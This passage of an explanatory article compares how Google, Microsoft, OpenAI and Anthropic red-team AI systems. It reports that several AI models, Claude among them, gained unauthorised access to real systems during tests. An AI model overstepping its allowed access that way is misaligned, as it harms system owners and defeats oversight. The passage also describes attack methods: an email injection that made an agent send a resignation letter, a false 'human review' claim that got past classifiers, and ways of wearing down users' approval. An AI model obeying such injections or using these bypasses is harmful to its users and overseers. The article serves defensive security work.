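The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. An agent can now take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, but it can't use the key if the company has already revoked it. The NCSC's findings are good evidence for Fabian's advice to lock systems down, but they cover only the attacks it knew about, and stealthier attacks are less likely to be among them.

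For now, the frameworks are also noisy and easy to detect, but an attacker who triggers every alarm can still succeed if the alarms come too late. The NCSC adds that future frameworks may be stealthier.

Fabian's prediction that high-volume criminals would adopt agents first has held up only in part. Criminals apparently carried out the six-hour theft, while a suspected Chinese espionage group tried and failed to build an automated attack framework with Gemini. But the FBI has since warned that state-sponsored groups also use Artex. Some of these groups may be less cautious than the attackers Fabian had in mind. Careful attackers are also harder to catch, so the public record will tend to show more of the careless ones, regardless of who adopted agents first.

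It's too early to judge the forecast about open-weight models, since even its early date is two months away. Attackers clearly find such models useful already. The NCSC partly blames "cheap, capable open models" for the rise, and Google suspects that another China-linked group ran them inside hacked cloud systems, where no AI company could monitor its prompts. Neither observation shows that open models have matched the leading models of August. The leading models have advanced since then, and NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) followed on 1 December. Even if Fabian turns out to be right, open models may still be well behind the best closed ones.

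### Building a red team agent

Fabian suggests that red teams build their own attacking agent. A team can begin by automating one part of an ordinary exercise, such as exploring the network, getting in, or moving from one machine to the next. It then adds another module in each exercise and eventually uses a coordinating program to link them into a complete attack. Fabian expects a team to have a robust system after "a handful of operations", but he gives no results from Google's own work to support that.

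The blue team benefits mainly because the red team can repeat an attack. In the hypothetical model theft, the red team could carry out the 12 actions by hand over several days, then have its agent repeat them at full speed. Comparing the two runs would show which alerts were useful only because the human attackers were slow. After the blue team shortens a delay, the agent can repeat the attack to test whether the change worked.

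Fabian's article doesn't discuss the risks of owning such a tool. The NCSC says that the frameworks attackers now use were designed for red teaming, so a company that builds one should restrict access to it as strictly as access to a valuable model.

The agent may also go beyond the scope of the exercise. In the summer of 2026, AI models built by four companies, including Google, got into real-world systems while undergoing security tests, as Martin reported in September. Most of them used basic means, such as exposed credentials. Unlike a human red teamer, an agent may not stop when it comes across customer data, so the company should block its access to customer data and outside systems before the exercise begins.

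## How the advice compares with that of Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also attack their own AI systems and publish advice based on what they find. Microsoft's advice is the closest to Fabian's. OpenAI and Anthropic more often use red teaming to judge a model before release, so they look for different risks and usually fix problems by changing the model or its filters.

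| Question | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is red teaming? | Playing a realistic attacker from start to finish | Probing whole systems, as an attacker or an ordinary user | Mostly testing models and products, with outside experts and automated attackers | Mostly testing models and their safeguards, with experts, governments and other models |
| Which risks? | Security (a separate team tests content) | Security and harmful content | Security and harmful content | Mainly misuse, especially threats to national security |
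| Who acts on findings? | Blue team, product owners and researchers | Product teams | Model trainers, product and security staff | Model trainers and safeguards staff |
| Does ordinary security help? | Yes, but less against prompt attacks | Yes, but designers should expect any output from a model | Yes, but not enough alone | Its red teaming guidance says little about this |

### Two jobs with the same name

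In July 2023, Fabian and Crisp distinguished red teaming from adversarial testing, while Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* treated the two terms as synonyms. Anthropic was concerned that models could gain abilities relevant to national security. Testing what a model can do is also called capability elicitation, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that people often use that term and "red teaming" interchangeably.

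Much of the disagreement between the companies arises because they are doing different jobs. A company defending itself needs to know whether an attacker could reach something valuable and whether anyone would notice, while a developer about to release a model needs to know what it will do for anyone who asks. If a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the answer is already harmful, and the tester doesn't need to break into anything afterwards. Trying single prompts is a sensible way to look for such answers, but it can't show whether a thief could copy the chatbot's weights.

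OpenAI recruits outsiders to help judge its models. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons: to discover new risks, to look for ways around existing protections, to bring in specialist knowledge, and to get an independent assessment. Scientists, for example, helped assess how well the o1 models could plan biology experiments. Some findings involve no attacker. Red teamers found that GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked.

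Ahmad and colleagues point out that a model tested before release may not yet have the detection and response measures that will surround the finished product. Such a test can show what the model would say, but not whether a blue team would catch the person asking. Fabian's exercises on live systems can test both.

OpenAI also does the kind of red teaming that Fabian describes. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced that SpecterOps, a security firm, was running simulated attacks on the company's corporate, cloud and production systems, partly to improve detection and response. The announcement reports no results, so it shows agreement with Fabian's advice but not whether following it worked.

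### Microsoft's eight lessons

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations. Of the products, 45% were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots (Microsoft's name for AI assistants), according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*.

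| Microsoft's lesson | Closest advice from Fabian and his co-authors |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can do and where people will use it | An attack that is harmless in the laboratory can be catastrophic in a product |
| Attackers don't need to compute gradients | Most attacks will be run-of-the-mill |
| Red teaming is not safety benchmarking | Simulate an attacker; don't just try single attacks |
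| Automation can cover more of the risks | Build a red team agent, one module at a time |
| Human judgement remains crucial | The attacker's mindset is the critical asset |
| Harm from AI content is widespread but hard to measure | None, since another Google team tests content |
| Language models amplify old security risks and add new ones | Traditional controls help, but prompt attacks need extra layers |
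| The work of securing AI is never complete | Try new techniques on old targets |

An attacker with a copy of a model uses its gradients to calculate the noise that will fool it. Microsoft's team often succeeded with simpler methods, such as writing instructions on an image.

One of its cases needed no attack on a model. A video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program for handling video, that had a server-side request forgery flaw. Such a flaw lets an outsider make a company's server send requests on their behalf. An attacker could upload a specially made video, and the server might then fetch internal resources that the attacker couldn't reach directly. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and ran it in an isolated environment without network access.

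Software updates and isolation are on Fabian's list of traditional security controls. The update removed the known flaw, and the isolation also limits the damage from flaws nobody has found yet. Testing only the AI model would have missed the problem.

The two companies differ more on scope. Microsoft describes its team as one of the first in the industry to cover both security and "responsible AI", which includes harmful and biased content. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore simulate ordinary users as well as attackers. They tested how a chatbot responded to someone in distress, and whether an image generator gave people stereotyped roles. Neither case involves an intruder for a blue team to detect. Measuring bias also takes many images, since a single picture of a male boss and a female secretary is weak evidence of bias.

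Microsoft's red team leaves the fixes to product teams, whereas Google's AI Red Team also works with researchers on new defences. Microsoft's arrangement gives its red team more time for the next operation. It works well when the problem is an outdated video program, but a product team can do little about a weakness in a model that another team built.

To deal with such weaknesses, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted input may output anything, including any private information it has received. The designer of an email assistant would then assume that it might write exactly what an attacker wants. If the assistant could send that text to a stranger without approval, the design would be unsafe even with a good filter. This advice goes further than Fabian and Crisp's, which is to check inputs and outputs, and is closer to Google's later use of fixed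 limits.

### Retraining a model and improving detection

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an AI agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained another language model to find prompt injections that would deceive this agent, rewarding it for attacks that succeed. The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection several times before choosing a final version.

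One successful attack used an email with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI retrained the agent against attacks the automated attacker had found and gave the new version to all Atlas users.

OpenAI later expanded this approach. Its *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained alongside the models defending against it, so each side had to keep improving. In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

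That is a large improvement. In the earlier example of 200 malicious emails, cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.05% would reduce the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 87% to about 10%. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker used in the test. OpenAI used new scenarios for the test, which helps, but a different attacker might still find weaknesses that GPT-Red doesn't test for.

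Retraining makes an attack less likely to work on any copy of the model, while better detection helps people respond to an attack in progress, including one that uses a stolen password and doesn't involve a model. A bank that rents its chatbot's model usually can't retrain it against new attacks, but it can write a rule that raises an alert when the chatbot tries to change many accounts. Most organisations are in the same position, so Fabian's advice on detection is more useful to them than OpenAI's training method. OpenAI also uses its findings for detection, since a record of a successful attack can reveal gaps in monitoring.

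Anthropic described a similar training cycle in June 2024, in an overview of its red teaming methods. *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that one model generates attacks, and Anthropic fine-tunes a model on the results to make it more robust. Anthropic calls the attacks "red team" and the fine-tuning "blue team". Fabian's blue team consists of people, so a company could have a blue team in Anthropic's sense without having anyone to monitor its alerts.

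The same overview covered testing by subject-matter experts, testing with images and other media, and open-ended testing by the public. Lazzaro reports that experts can find problems others would miss, but that their work is hard to scale and often reveals isolated failures that show little about a model's overall safety. Anthropic therefore wanted to turn expert findings into repeatable evaluations. An expert's successful prompts become the basis for a larger set of automated tests that staff can run on each new model.

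OpenAI turned red teamers' prompts into automated tests for DALL-E 3, its image generator. According to Ahmad and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote variations on the prompts, and a classifier then checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote the harmful ones. Such tests make it easy to check whether an old weakness has returned, but they can become too easy for newer models. OpenAI says its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests by July 2026.

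### Government testers and detection

Google has published no example of a red team exercise that improved its detection. Anthropic and OpenAI have published such examples, though theirs involve detecting forbidden requests rather than intruders. Both companies worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

The two agencies tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to detect attempts to get around a model's rules. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a false claim of human review could get a request past the classifiers. The testers also hid requests in ciphers and split harmful text into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised requests. After one especially broad attack,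 it redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

Anthropic gave the testers much more than an outside attacker would have, including models without safeguards, design documents and the classifiers' scores. This makes testing more efficient, but a successful attack under these conditions isn't evidence that an ordinary criminal could do the same.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on the company's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the company improved its monitoring by testing it against the agency's attacks. By the end, developing a new attack triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. This is close to what Fabian wants from red teaming, but OpenAI had switched off its banning system for the tests,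 so the tests couldn't show whether a ban would have come in time.

Anthropic has since reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In the summer of 2026 it said it was planning an independent review with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Restricting a model's access and monitoring its actions are also central to Fabian's advice, whether the model is acting for an attacker or going beyond its task.

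### Old flaws in new agents

CAISI also provided a public example of a mixed attack, which Google's publications lack. In July 2025 its experts found two conventional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the user's behalf. They first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. According to OpenAI, they then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

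OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A team that looked only for software flaws might have dismissed the two flaws it found, and a team that only wrote prompts would probably have missed them. The case strongly supports Fabian's practice of pairing hackers with machine-learning specialists.

OpenAI has also moved towards limiting what a deceived agent can do. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps the refunds they can give. The company looks for places where untrusted text can influence the agent and where the agent can do something dangerous, such as sending information to a stranger. If ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check can block it or ask the user first.

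Asking the user for approval is less reliable than it sounds. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that getting around human approval was the red team's most consistently successful method in a year of attacks on agents. The testers tired users out with requests or divided a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. They also exploited some systems in which the agent didn't always ask for approval. Microsoft gives no success rates, but the finding is a reason for caution about Google's use of confirmation as a fixed rule.

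Microsoft recommends breaking complex actions into their parts and writing the approval message from the commands the agent is about to run, not from the agent's own description of them. It says that actions that are hard to undo should need stricter approval. It also says that companies should check the descriptions of an agent's tools as carefully as code, because an attacker who changes a description can redirect the agent without altering any program. Fabian and Crisp treat a model as a kind of code, and Microsoft's advice extends that idea to the ordinary text an agent reads.

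Microsoft's findings also support Fabian's warning that prompt attacks are harder to detect. Some attackers introduce misleading information early in a session and exploit it many steps later. No single step looks suspicious, so defenders need to examine the whole session. Most of the systems Microsoft tested couldn't do this.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* says traditional cyber defences alone are "no longer sufficient", but much of what it recommends is traditional work done faster. AI agents look for flaws, reproduce them, find the responsible team and write a fix. OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day of an internal campaign. It also found that some fixes had entered the code but hadn't reached every running system. A red team finding therefore shouldn't count as fixed until someone has retested the live product.

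### What outside researchers would change

Fabian's advice to attack whole systems has support from outside the companies. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that AI red teaming focuses too much on how models behave and too little on how they interact with software, users and organisations. They want a dedicated blue team to work with the red team throughout a system's life. They write that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless someone tracks each finding, fixes it according to its risk, and checks that the fix hasn't caused a new problem.

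Part of Majumdar and colleagues' criticism applies to Google too. They think testing a finished system comes too late, and that a red team should first ask whether a problem needs AI at all. Fabian's AI Red Team mainly attacks deployed systems. Fabian says Google won't launch a feature it can't make safe, which is close to their view, but by the time a company makes that decision, it has already spent money on the feature and has a reason to keep it. Majumdar and colleagues argue for their method but don't test it, and they acknowledge that some cybersecurity practices may not transfer to AI.

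In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue for merging AI red teams with cyber red teams, which attack ordinary computer systems. They cite a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, while the AI papers left out several standard stages of a cyber exercise, such as scanning a system for weaknesses. The review covers published papers, so it may understate how much companies already combine the two, as Google and Microsoft do.

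Some researchers would prefer separate institutions for reporting AI flaws because AI differs so much from other software. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, regardless of its type. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent needed both AI and conventional software weaknesses, which supports Sinha and colleagues' view of how to build a red team but doesn't settle who should handle reports of flaws.

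Sinha and colleagues also warn that many AI flaws have no patch. Researchers have studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for over a decade but have made little progress in preventing them. Ordinary computing has a few similar problems, such as Spectre, a family of processor flaws that engineers can reduce but not fully remove. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend recording the general weakness separately from each attack that exploits it. If a new filter stops one malicious email, the company can close the report on that email but should keep prompt injection on its list of open risks.

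This supports Fabian's lesson that some findings have no simple fix, and his advice to use several layers of defence. It also makes sharing findings more important, because another company's model may have the same weakness. For example, Sinha and colleagues report that researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, and OpenAI patched it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability, although training data extraction is one of the six attacks on Fabian and Crisp's list.
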